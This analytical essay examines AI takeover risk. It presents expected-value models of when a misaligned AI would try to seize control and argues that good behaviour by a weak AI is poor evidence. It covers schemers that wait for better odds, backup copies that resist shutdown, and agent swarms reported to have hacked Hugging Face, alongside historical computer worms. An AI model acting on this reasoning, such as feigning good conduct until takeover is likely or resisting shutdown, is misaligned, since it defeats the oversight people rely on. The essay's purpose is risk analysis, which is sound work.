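An AI might need decades to become self-sufficient. Chipmaking relies on specialized suppliers in many countries, and some of what their workers know has never been written down. Carlsmith grants much of this, noting that much scientific work needs laboratories and physical experiments, that the world's infrastructure is designed for human use, and that an AI seeking power might well fail to get or keep it. If an AI depended on human industry for 30 years, it would need to keep a great many people alive and working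 throughout, and they would have all that time to notice what it was doing and stop it.

This objection is flawed because control does not require self-sufficiency. Dictators depend on farmers to feed them and soldiers to guard them, yet many have stayed in power for decades. Karnofsky makes a similar point on Cold Takes. Using a forecast in which the first AI able to do a remote worker's job arrives around 2036, he estimates that its developer could run several hundred million copies for a year on the computing power used to train it, equivalent to roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies worked together and had some servers safe from shutdown, they could earn money, recruit people and break into computer systems long before they could make a chip.

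An AI's dependence on people would still give them leverage, because the engineers who run a power station can turn it off. To use that leverage, people would have to know what was happening, agree on what to do and be able to withstand the consequences. Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many backup copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer, including those that hospitals, banks and food suppliers use. A long period of dependence would therefore make extinction much less likely while it lasted, but loss of control only somewhat less likely.

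### When a takeover attempt becomes worthwhile

We can extend the earlier model of a parasitic attacker to an AI that must choose between living off its host and trying to take over. The patient parasite in that model took a third of the host's value each period and could expect 1.67V in total, where V is the value available to take from the host in one period. Suppose a successful takeover would be worth T to the AI, and a failed attempt would be worth nothing because people would shut the AI down.

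If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pT on average. This is better than continued parasitism when

p > 1.67V / T

Dependence on the host restrains the AI only weakly when a successful takeover is worth a lot. The AI does better by trying once its chance of success exceeds 1.7% if takeover is worth 100V, or 33% if it is worth only 5V.

Fear of retaliation could add a lot to the AI's restraint. Suppose people would respond to a failed attempt by destroying other AIs with the same goal, and the AI would count that as a loss of 50V. With a prize of 100V, the threshold rises from 1.7% to about 34%. A credible threat could protect people much better than the AI's dependence on them, provided they could still carry it out after a failed attempt.

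An AI above the threshold might also wait because its chances could improve. Suppose the prize is worth 100V, and the AI has a 10% chance of winning it now but will have a 50% chance in the next period. An attempt now is worth 10V, while waiting is worth about 40V after allowing for the chance that the host collapses first. So the AI would behave well for another period, even though it already has reason to prefer an attempt to a lifetime of parasitism.

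Good conduct by a weak AI is therefore little evidence of how it would behave with more power. When a takeover has a 1% chance of success, an AI that shares its developers' aims will behave well, and so will a misaligned AI whose threshold for attempting one is 1.7%. Observing AIs at that level can expose only those that would act on a 1% chance and those that overestimate their chances.

Commenters on MIRI's essay *The Problem* argued over this point. One compared the first critical try to raising a dragon in a city, where lessons from the baby dragon have to work the first time on one strong enough to burn the city down, however slowly it grows up.

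Another commenter thought the argument needed to explain what about the new situation would make safety methods fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though Australia is a new environment. The commenter agreed that it would be foolish to trust AIs with great power merely because they had behaved well without it. But the commenter saw no particular reason why methods that prevented scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate, should suddenly stop working once AIs become capable of taking over.

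The second commenter is right that a new situation doesn't by itself make failure likely. If developers have prevented scheming, a better chance of success gives the AI no reason to change its behavior. But developers would need evidence of this beyond the AI's good behavior, because a competent schemer would behave well too.

### Modest, short-term and mixed goals

In the model, an AI adds up everything it expects to gain from each option and chooses the one with the larger total. Real AI systems may not work like this.

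Power-seeking AIs might care mainly about the near future. Carlsmith finds this possibility especially interesting because such an AI has less reason to pretend to be harmless for years to gain power later. It would also be more likely to give up power once it had finished using it.

The model supports his view. Suppose a takeover brought the AI V in every period from then on, instead of being worth a fixed amount. The takeover's total value would be V/(1 − d), where d is again the weight the AI gives to the next period. The table compares this with the value of remaining a parasite.

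| Weight on the next period (d) | Share a parasite would take | Value of parasitism | Value of lasting control | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 5.03V | 100V | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.67V | 10V | 17% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.09V | 3.3V | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | V | 2V | 50% |

A parasitic AI that cares little about the future takes more of its host's value each period, but it needs a much better chance of success before it attempts a takeover. A more patient AI, which takes only 10% each period, would attempt one at a 5% chance of success. So in this model, a misaligned AI that does very little damage is more dangerous than one that does a lot, because its patience makes lasting control more valuable to it.

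Short-term goals would therefore be a protection if developers could ensure that AIs had only those, but Carlsmith doubts that developers can rely on this. Companies want AI to run factories and manage long projects, and training on tasks with many steps may well produce longer-term goals. A very capable system could also do a lot of harm in a short time. OpenAI's agents, for example, had little need for a long-term plan to break into Hugging Face.

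An AI might also have a goal that it can satisfy with modest means. If a takeover were worth only 2V to it, it would choose a takeover attempt over parasitism only if the attempt had more than an 83% chance of success. MIRI would answer that even such an AI has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it finishes. But an AI can resist shutdown without taking over the world, and if its goal is limited, a takeover might add a lot of unnecessary risk.

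Finally, an AI might have many conflicting goals. Amodei rejects the assumption that AI models single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, and says his company's researchers have found them to be psychologically much more complex. An AI could want more computing power but be unwilling to hurt anyone to get it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) goes further and argues that any AI intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence.

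Carlsmith gives a good reason to doubt Franzen's argument. Developers can program a chess computer to try to lose, and making it more intelligent will make it better at losing rather than convince it that it ought to win. An AI could likewise understand exactly what people value without valuing it. Even an AI that valued humanity's existence might not want humans in charge. It could keep people safe while making sure that they never again had the power to overrule it.

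These objections make it implausible that every misaligned AI would attempt a takeover as soon as the odds were favorable. Mixed goals seem the most promising of the three, since current models already appear to have them. But developers could rely on this protection only if they knew that an AI's unwillingness to seize power would hold when seizing it became easy, and good behavior by a weaker system is poor evidence of that.

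### Amodei's warning about the internet

Amodei doesn't think that mixed goals remove the risk. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a swarm of agents with similar misalignment but greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months, such agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without adequate safeguards.

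The claim is about what a swarm would be able to do, and Amodei doesn't say how likely this is to happen. This is easy to miss in a short summary. Berkowitz (2026), for example, writes in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* that agent swarms could "take over the internet as soon as six months from now".

The world could survive the damage Amodei estimates, since several hundred billion dollars is less than 1% of annual world output. But a botnet works only if its machines stay on, so their owners could lose control of them long before losses reached that size. The important word in his warning is "persistent". If owners could clean their computers faster than the botnet reinfected them, the takeover would be an expensive version of something the internet has been through before. If they couldn't, the financial damage would be a poor measure of the harm.

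*Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with him. But they were responding to his call for slower development and more outside scrutiny, so their agreement adds little support to the claim about the internet.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's reaction is more informative, because they think warnings of human extinction from AI are wrong and counterproductive. They call Amodei's wording somewhat hyperbolic, but consider what he describes "not obviously outside the realm of possibility" and worth studying. Five years ago, before capable AI agents existed, Narayanan was already telling his computer security students at Princeton that a chain of failures could bring down essentially the whole internet for a long time, and that this might alter civilization.

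They also explain why people may have learned too little about this danger from decades of manageable losses. Companies have an incentive to limit the cost of everyday attacks, but markets are bad at pricing rare disasters that would hurt everyone at once. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, doesn't insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that security researchers have hardly studied such disasters either.

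They only partly agree with Amodei, because they think AI makes existing weaknesses worse but do not share his fear of losing control of it. Narayanan's lecture was about the internet no longer working, while Amodei's botnet would need it to keep working for the attacker. Spare equipment and offline backups would help in both cases, but people facing the botnet would also have to remove the attacker and keep it out while it tried to stop them.

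## The view that human adversaries already show such failures can be survived

Amodei's botnet would fight back when its victims tried to remove it. For centuries, police officers, soldiers and spy-catchers have dealt with human attackers who fight back, and some people expect AI to pose the same kind of problem.

Zack Korman, the security engineer who expects people to learn from AI failures, is one of them. In his October 2026 debate with Shapira, he said that people could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center", a play on Amodei's description of powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Korman was already worried about AI killing everyone in 2016, when he was reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, but he has since changed his mind. He said that human history is full of moments that could have gone badly but didn't.

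### The argument and its premises

Korman was speaking off the cuff, so the steps below are a reconstruction:

1. Human adversaries are intelligent. They plan, hide and adapt, and some seek power over everyone they can reach.
2. They have often succeeded, and other people learned from those successes how to stop the next attempt.
3. No human adversary has ever beaten humanity so thoroughly that nobody could recover.
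4. A misaligned AI would be an adversary of broadly the same kind.
5. So people can expect to survive AI failures too, and to learn from them.

Premise 1 is plainly true, and it covers human adversaries who behave well until they have more to gain by stopping. Kim Philby began spying for the Soviet Union in the 1930s, rose to run the section of British intelligence that worked against the Soviet Union, and fled to Moscow only in 1963. For much of that time, his colleagues took his good work as a sign of loyalty. Britain recovered because he never had enough power to stop others from investigating him.

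Premise 2 is true most of the time. Law is probably the largest collection of such lessons, since judges and legislators have spent centuries revising it in response to people who cheat, steal and seize power. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko made a similar case for computers in his 2019 essay *Cybersecurity is not very important*. He wrote in the abstract, reprinted in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (Schneier, 2019), that breaches were rising and hysteria about them was rising faster, yet the world was doing remarkably well. He mostly credited methods long used to protect physical property that people had adapted to computers, and he expected this "chewing gum and baling wire" approach to remain adequate.

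Schneier, a security expert, agreed about the past but worried that computers able to act in the physical world would make security a matter of life and death. Some of his readers were harsher. One argued that a few rare events cause most of the harm, so a long run of small losses is poor evidence about the largest possible one. Another pointed out that Odlyzko does not claim a "digital Pearl Harbor" will never happen. Odlyzko's essay therefore supports premise 2 well, but it can't show that the worst case is survivable.

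The political commentator Richard Hanania adds a reason to expect the lessons early. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) argues that the risks of new technologies usually become apparent quickly, noting that people died as soon as cars, airplanes and railroads came into use. He compares most of the alarming AI incidents to crash tests in which engineers have removed the seatbelts and airbags, so that damage to the dummies proves little about the finished car.

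Some risks take much longer to appear. Manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, for more than forty years before chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments still managed to phase them out. But cars and gases can't change their behavior because someone is testing them, so Hanania's examples fit accidents better than adversaries.

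Kapoor and Narayanan have better evidence, because it concerns AI itself. They observe that "rogue" agents became notorious in 2026 while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Premise 2 depends on early failures of this kind. But they also admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. These errors matter because an early failure is of little use as a warning if the company doesn't act on it before the next model is ready.

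Premise 3 holds for humanity as a whole but not for many individual societies. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and enslaved the survivors, so no later Carthaginian government could apply the lessons of the defeat. The Aztec Empire did not recover from the Spanish conquest of 1521. The global record is also biased toward survival, because if an adversary had ever permanently defeated everyone, no free historian would be left to record it. The record still provides some evidence, because people could observe near misses, and no conqueror has come close to defeating everyone. Even the British Empire at its height covered only about a quarter of the world's land.

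The fate of Carthage is awkward for both sides. Rome's destruction of the city refutes the claim that only AI could cause an unrecoverable failure. But it also shows that intelligent adversaries sometimes win permanently, which is not the point Korman had in mind.

### Police work and war

Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from adversaries, but he distinguishes adversaries who can defeat a society permanently from those who can't. A reader of his May 4, 2026 essay on irretrievability suggested that he was treating war as a special case because evidence from before a war is of so little use during it. He replied that this wasn't the reason. A city that loses to criminals still has its police and courts and can try something else, whereas France had no second try once its defenses failed in 1940.

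France had prepared carefully for that war. In 1929 it began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border, with underground railways for supplies and even air conditioning. The line would have worked very well in the First World War. It left a gap at the Ardennes, a region of hills and thick forest, because French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more likely a week. That would give them time to move troops into place. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly, with enough aircraft overhead to keep the French from bombing them on the way. France fell within weeks, before it could correct the weakness in its defenses.

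Some readers thought Yudkowsky had the history wrong. They understood the Maginot Line as meant to push any German attack north into Belgium and the Netherlands, where the best French and British troops would be waiting, and it did. The plan failed because other German forces broke through further south and encircled those troops. Yudkowsky answered that this possibility had already come up in war games and the high command had dismissed it. France had the same number of chances to fix the plan whichever part of it failed.

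The example damages premise 2 more than premise 3. France had just fought Germany for four years and had studied the war closely, but it still drew some wrong lessons. Beating an adversary can make people too confident that it will act the same way next time.

The argument from human adversaries refutes the claim that an intelligent opponent makes trial and error impossible, since people often learn from thieves, spies and invading armies. But Yudkowsky doesn't hold that view. He holds that an opponent who wins decisively leaves nobody able to repair the loss, and the argument doesn't refute this. In the same discussion, he agreed that humans engineered to be much smarter than everyone else could pose a problem that people get only one try to solve, though he thought it would be significantly easier than AI.

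Korman seems to see where he and Shapira disagree. When Shapira told him to expect major qualitative shifts, Korman said that of course he did, and that Shapira had to convince him that people would be unable to reverse the damage.

### The AI gets only one try too

Several readers applied Yudkowsky's point to the AI. If a takeover succeeds or fails in a single attempt, the AI is also doing something for the first time and cannot start again. One reader asked whether we should therefore expect its first attempt to fail, as so many first attempts at difficult engineering do.

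Another reader gave what seems to be the right answer. Both sides in a war get one try, and one of them often succeeds. Germany's 1940 plan was a single gamble, and it worked. To win, a side only has to blunder less than its opponent. Yudkowsky's comparison to space probes is misleading here, because a probe has no opponent who might also make a mistake. The number of tries alone therefore doesn't determine who would win.

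However, the same reader doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent later ones. If people defeat one AI and then build another, the new AI can make its own attempt, and people would not recover from a single loss. How long they survive therefore depends on how much they learn from each attempt they defeat.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success in each row, and the attempts' outcomes are independent.

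| How the AI's chance of success changes | People still in control after 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| It falls to 10% divided by the number of the attempt | 74% | 59% |
| It halves each time | 81% | 81% |

The middle row comes from another reader's observation about the harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on), which grows without limit. If the danger falls only as fast as the terms of that series, people lose eventually, although it may take a very long time. If it halves each time, they have about an 81% chance of never losing. Korman's optimism is reasonable if people learn as fast as in the bottom row. The record of human adversaries doesn't show that people would learn that fast, since police forces have had centuries of practice and crime continues.

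### Who would free everyone?

France did get another chance, but it could not have reversed its defeat alone. Germany had not beaten Britain, the United States or the Soviet Union, so Allied armies, with Free French troops among them, were able to land in Normandy in June 1944 and reach Paris that August.

If an AI took control of the whole world, no undefeated country would be left to send an army. Korman replies that someone would step in sooner. Shapira said he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies who held a stop button. In response, Korman imagined another company telling OpenAI's staff that their AI was out of hand, the staff finding that they couldn't stop it, and Donald Trump ordering drone strikes. Drones would work against a few known buildings but would be much less useful against the scattered backup copies that Carlsmith imagines, and someone would have to order the strikes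 while they could still make a difference.

Other AIs are the allies most often proposed. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam wants many companies and countries to have powerful AI and to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". In *AI Vs. Human Value Drift*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that if some AIs wanted to kill everyone, others that didn't could overrule them. He sees the danger in a shift of the typical AI's values, weighted by power, because then there would be no friendly majority to appeal to.

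Yudkowsky rejects the whole scheme because he expects superintelligent AIs to bargain with one another and divide up the gains, with no reason to leave a share for people. That prediction assumes that none of the AIs cares about people, since one that did would bargain on their behalf.

A less extreme worry is that a friendly AI that defeated a hostile one would end up very powerful, and people would be counting on it to give the power back. After Soviet troops drove the Germans out of Poland in the Second World War, Poland spent more than four decades under governments that answered to Moscow. Naam's proposal at least means people wouldn't be relying on a single rescuer. He says he would reconsider it if he really believed that one AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk.

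Societies have sometimes recovered from a decisive loss without outside help. Francisco Franco won the Spanish Civil War in 1939 and ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spain held free elections two years later. Old age has ended many dictatorships that no opponent could overthrow, but it would not end the rule of an AI that could copy itself onto new machines.

The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks the question of rescue won't come up. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, because no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. His reasons are that training takes enormous amounts of capital, each model improves fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

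Korman's argument was missing this premise. With it, conclusion 5 follows much more easily. His reasons make it fairly unlikely that one company's new model will suddenly outclass everyone else's, but they don't rule out Carlsmith's case of several AIs taking over together.

### How far the resemblance goes

People who know both fields disagree most about premise 4. Shapira told Korman that a billion minds running at ten times human speed could take over the world, and Korman disagreed.

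Speed matters because learning takes time. One of Yudkowsky's readers described the failures in his essay in terms of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. On this account, disaster comes when the system drifts faster than anyone can correct it. France spent years building its forts but had only days to respond once they proved insufficient.

Suppose that an attack requires 20 days of planning and 10 days of physical work, such as moving equipment, and that defenders need 14 days to notice and stop it. A human attacker needs 30 days and loses. An AI that thinks ten times as fast needs only 2 days of planning, so it finishes in 12 days and wins. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save it less than 2 more days, because the physical work would still take 10. Defenders who could respond within 9 days would therefore beat an attacker no matter how fast it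 thought. This supports Korman as long as an attack needs slow physical steps, but it is much less reassuring about attacks that happen entirely inside computers.

Human conspirators are also vulnerable because they need many other people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A would-be dictator has to worry about every general, guard and clerk who might refuse or talk. An AI could fill many of those positions with copies of itself, which would start out with the same aims and have no family to protect or police reward to collect.

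Copies don't necessarily cooperate, however. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, describe swarms of agents that worked together during the summer of 2026, chose leaders and even sacrificed themselves for the group. But they also write that the agents debated and pressured one another, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they had agreed perfectly. Copying also helps defenders, because developers can put identical copies of one AI into the same situation a thousand times and compare what they do, which spy-catchers could never do with a spy like Philby.

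The most sharply disputed difference between AI and human adversaries is that an AI could become more skilled than any human. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch that slowed the WannaCry worm in 2017, doesn't believe superintelligence is even physically possible, according to Shapira. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more careful objection, quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can know about the world only what observation and experiment can reveal. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people.

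Alexander is right that the trend doesn't depend on a precise definition. Computers have also overtaken people abruptly before. According to MIRI, AI went within about a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals at the game Go to never losing one against the strongest. Anyone who had relied on decades of human victories would have been badly wrong. This is a serious problem for step 5, which relies on the same kind of record.

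Pinker's point about experiment still has some merit. AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program, became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself, as Transformer notes. This was possible because Go has fixed rules and a computer can simulate a game perfectly. Nobody can rehearse a takeover of the real world millions of times, or predict from first principles how a particular general will react to a strange order. An AI could therefore plan far better than people and still have to guess about much of what decides the outcome.

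Hutchins's objection supports premise 4 less than it seems to. Even if each of Shapira's billion minds were no cleverer than a capable person, their speed and numbers would make them unlike any gang or army.

### Does an AI in training think back?

Some security practitioners object to treating AI as an adversary. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian says agents are just mathematics and people should treat them as disposable. Breakthrough Journal's essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents that hacked Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without autonomy.

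For security purposes, an AI is an adversary if it finds ways around whatever people do to stop it, so neither point settles whether AI can be one. A chess program is mathematics and has no volition in any rich sense, but it will still take an undefended queen.

The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope has a better objection. Pope is unusually optimistic about alignment, which he called "basically solved" in an October 2023 debate (Shapira, *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*). In a written exchange with critics, he argued that the habits of computer security fit alignment research badly, because a hacker studies a defense in order to defeat it and the mathematical rules that determine how training changes an AI do not. If an AI learns the wrong lesson from its training examples, the developers have a technical problem, but no one is working to keep them from solving it.

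Pope's example was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Models often pick up shortcuts that happen to fit a small set of examples. With enough earlier training on ordinary text, RoBERTa came to prefer the grammatical rules the researchers had in mind over such shortcuts. Pope took this as a sign that developers had made enormous progress in getting AI to generalize as they intend.

One critic replied that in AI the intelligence is inside the system. He agreed that the training process isn't trying to trick anyone, but argued that it searches for a program that scores well, and that this program may be able to think about its developers and what they want to see. Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would do this, and that a security expert's suspicion would then be appropriate.

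They still disagree about how often training produces such an AI. The critic thinks aligned AI is a narrow target that most choices of training data and scoring will miss. Pope thinks training on huge amounts of human text has made it much easier to hit. Shapira objected that Pope trusted present evidence too far, and compared him to someone who looked at the Earth a million years ago, saw fish that swim and beavers that build dams, and concluded that no species would ever reach the moon.

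If Pope is right, developers have an easier job than internet defenders as long as they avoid creating a misaligned AI, because no opponent is adapting to their fixes. If they do create one, they may not notice that they now have such an opponent. It would also start with whatever access its developers had given it for its work, whereas a hacker usually has to break in first.

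## Did restraint or lack of ability limit the damage?

Hackers have done far less damage than the number of security holes would have allowed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that devastating attacks are already possible and have not happened because attackers held back, not because defenses are robust. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), come close to the opposite view about destructive worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without a person's help. They think plenty of people would release such a worm but almost none of them can build one.

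If attackers could have wrecked the networks but chose not to, an AI with different aims would be a new danger even if it were no more skilled than a government's hackers. If most attackers lacked the ability, anyone who gained it would be dangerous, including an angry teenager with a good enough AI model.

The most useful cases are attacks by people with little or no stake in the network. These attackers weren't collecting ransoms or spying, so a need to keep the victims' computers running can't explain why they didn't do more damage.

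### Amateurs with little at stake

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which at the time connected about 60,000 computers. He wanted to find out how big the network was, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) recounts that a friend told a reporter the worm was a harmless experiment and had spread because of a programming error. Within hours, the worm had reached up to 6,000 machines and clogged them with copies of itself. Researchers at MIT, Berkeley and elsewhere took the program apart overnight, and some sites disconnected from the network.

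*Computer Security* (1989), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, reports that most sites had removed the worm after two days and that it apparently did no permanent damage. The cost was mostly lost staff time and computer time, with estimates ranging from about $100,000 to $10 million. The report adds that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. So Morris could probably have done much worse, but he doesn't seem to have intended any harm.

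SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, spread much faster. Nobody has identified its author or motive. It appeared on January 25, 2003, and the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, or at least 75,000 (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). IT World Canada mentions canceled flights, failing cash machines and interference with elections. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls that the investment bank where he worked in security cut itself off from the internet for a week and lost millions of dollars.

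Slammer produced so much traffic that it slowed its own spread, and restarting an infected machine removed it. It still reached nearly every machine it could infect, but it carried no instructions to damage their data. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at Berkeley, said whoever wrote it could have made a slightly larger version that erased hard drives, according to Route Fifty's *Sapphire signals a new type of threat, experts say* (2003). Fear of prison doesn't explain this restraint very well, since releasing the worm was already a serious crime. More likely the author had no particular wish to destroy strangers' files.

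Halstead and Righetti looked for a pattern across many such worms. They started from a list by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer of 21 cyberattacks since 1998 that hit a significant number of companies and, according to at least one public source, did more than $800 million in damage. Seventeen of the 21 were worms. For each worm, they recorded the likely author and aim, the number of infected systems, and whether it wiped, encrypted or corrupted data.

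Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared between 1999 and 2004, and individual hackers probably wrote most of them. Only two of the 13 damaged data, but one of those two, ILOVEYOU, reached about 50 million computers in 2000.

The worm writers' aims are hard to establish. Halstead and Righetti say ILOVEYOU may have been meant to cause broad destruction or prove skill, but the Filipino student who wrote it said two decades later that he had wanted passwords to get online without paying. Halstead and Righetti could find no aim for five of the 17 worms. Healey remembers the hackers of the time as mostly amateurs after laughs or bragging rights.

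The costs are even less certain. Healey uses Johansmeyer's figures to put the losses from these worms at more than $250 billion between 1999 and 2004. But Johansmeyer chose the higher estimate where sources disagreed, and the estimates varied widely. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, while Johansmeyer lists $65 billion. The Melissa worm's creator admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million in damage, but another source puts the figure at over $1 billion. The counts of infected machines are better evidence than these estimates.

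In the years when almost any competent hacker could release a worm, most who did so didn't destroy data. But their lack of interest in destroying it was poor protection, because a single worm that did destroy data reached 50 million computers.

### Why the amateurs stopped

Amateurs disappear from the list after 2004. According to Healey, Microsoft, whose software had let in many of the worms, had taken 8,500 employees off new Windows features for two months while it retrained its staff to design secure software. Halstead and Righetti write that the company also began filtering email and made regular updates the default, which raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5% to 90%. Writing malicious software also became much more work. ILOVEYOU had taken about two person-weeks to develop, while in a sample Halstead and Righetti cite, the average program took about one person-month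 in 2000 and ten in 2018.

Lack of ability is the better explanation here, because hobbyists are unlikely to have lost interest in mischief just when Microsoft fixed its software. Money may also have played a part. Healey describes a "rise of the professionals" in the mid-2000s, when hacking began to pay, and this may have drawn skilled people away from hacking to show off.

Some of those professionals had plenty of ability. A Ukrainian criminal group infected about 10 million machines with the Conficker worm in 2008. The worm spread so widely that security experts around the world began watching it. That attention made the group afraid of arrest, so it never used the worm for a major attack.

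### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Within eleven weeks, two governments had used some of them in worms. The leak is the nearest thing to an experiment on this question, because it suddenly made attacks easier without changing anyone's motives.

WannaCry came first, on May 12. The United States has charged three North Koreans with making it, apparently to raise money for their government. The worm locked files for ransom. It infected about 230,000 systems in roughly seven hours, including some in English hospitals, before Marcus Hutchins triggered the kill switch its makers had left in the program. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion, but the attackers' accounts received only about $250,000.

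The two GovAI researchers call the kill switch an unforced error, though they allow that the makers may have wanted some control over the spread, which would suggest restraint. Hutchins thinks the worm got out before its makers intended. Microsoft had also published a patch two months before the worm spread, so many potential victims were already safe.

Russia released NotPetya on June 27 to damage Ukraine, with which it was already at war. The worm displayed a ransom note, but it was a wiper, and paying could not recover the files. It infected perhaps 500,000 machines in Ukraine and 670,000 worldwide, though these numbers rest on an estimate by one anonymous security expert. The damage was probably around $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti base this figure mainly on work by Crosignani and colleagues, who counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies that the worm hit directly and another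 $7.3 billion among businesses that depended on them. The worm entered the global network of the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation.

NotPetya stopped spreading because it ran out of machines to infect, not because anyone switched it off. Its makers had designed it to spread inside an organization's network but not from one organization to another. Halstead and Righetti think a simple change would have let it spread worldwide. Russia showed restraint by limiting the worm's spread, because it wanted to hurt Ukraine and not everyone. But it was careless, and the worm also hit many Russian companies.

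Before Hutchins found the kill switch, WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that rate, if nobody had installed the patch, the worm would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers in another 13 hours. Halstead and Righetti calculate that this would have caused nearly $4 trillion in damage, but they reject that estimate. Owners would have unplugged their machines, and the worm would have run short of new targets. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may also have stopped work already, so losing the rest would add less damage.

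Their estimate for a worst-case version of either worm is on the order of $100 billion, a little over 0.1% of 2017 world output, which was about $80 trillion. Many companies would have had a terrible year, but more ability or less restraint would not by itself have caused damage that nobody could recover from.

### Ukraine's power grid and Viasat

On December 23, 2015, hackers from Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, apparently to intimidate the country. Engineers ended the blackout by going to the substations and switching the power back on by hand. Customers lost about 73 megawatt-hours of electricity. Even at $10 per kilowatt-hour, many times the market price, that electricity would be worth less than $1 million, though this doesn't count the damage to the power companies' computers. A year later, the same hackers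 cut off power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

The attack on Kyiv makes it harder to believe Lewis's suggestion that Russia could perhaps have done more. In 2019 Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, reexamined the software and concluded that the attackers had also tried to cause physical damage to the grid that could have taken weeks or months to repair, but failed because they made mistakes. If Slowik is right, people have mistaken a failed attempt to do much worse damage for restraint. The hackers tried to cause another blackout in April 2022, but Ukrainian defenders stopped them.

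On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian military intelligence attacked Viasat, an American satellite company whose customers included Ukraine's armed forces. The attack disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, evidently to disrupt Ukrainian communications. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring but kept turning. The damage stayed within one part of one satellite network, and Viasat stabilized the network within days. The full cost is not public, but Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March.

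Russia had little reason by then to limit the damage to Ukraine, and it accepted damage in Germany too. The modest results of its cyberattacks therefore look more like the limit of what its hackers could do in the time they had than like restraint. But Russia doesn't seem to have released another worm like NotPetya, even during the invasion. Halstead and Righetti suggest that Russia may have feared the backlash from other countries, but they accept that it may also have lacked the tools or preferred to save them for spying.

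### Who could build a destructive worm, and who would release it?

The GovAI researchers' main claim about ability is that developing an "elite exploit" is probably harder than all the other work of making a destructive worm combined. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. They call one elite if it works without the victim clicking on anything, gives the attacker at least an administrator's control over the machine, and is effective against software on more than 10 million systems.

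Some evidence suggests that lack of ability limited the damage. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and governments pay millions of dollars for others like it. Those two worms, which appeared after the exploit leaked, are the only major ones on Johansmeyer's list since 2009.

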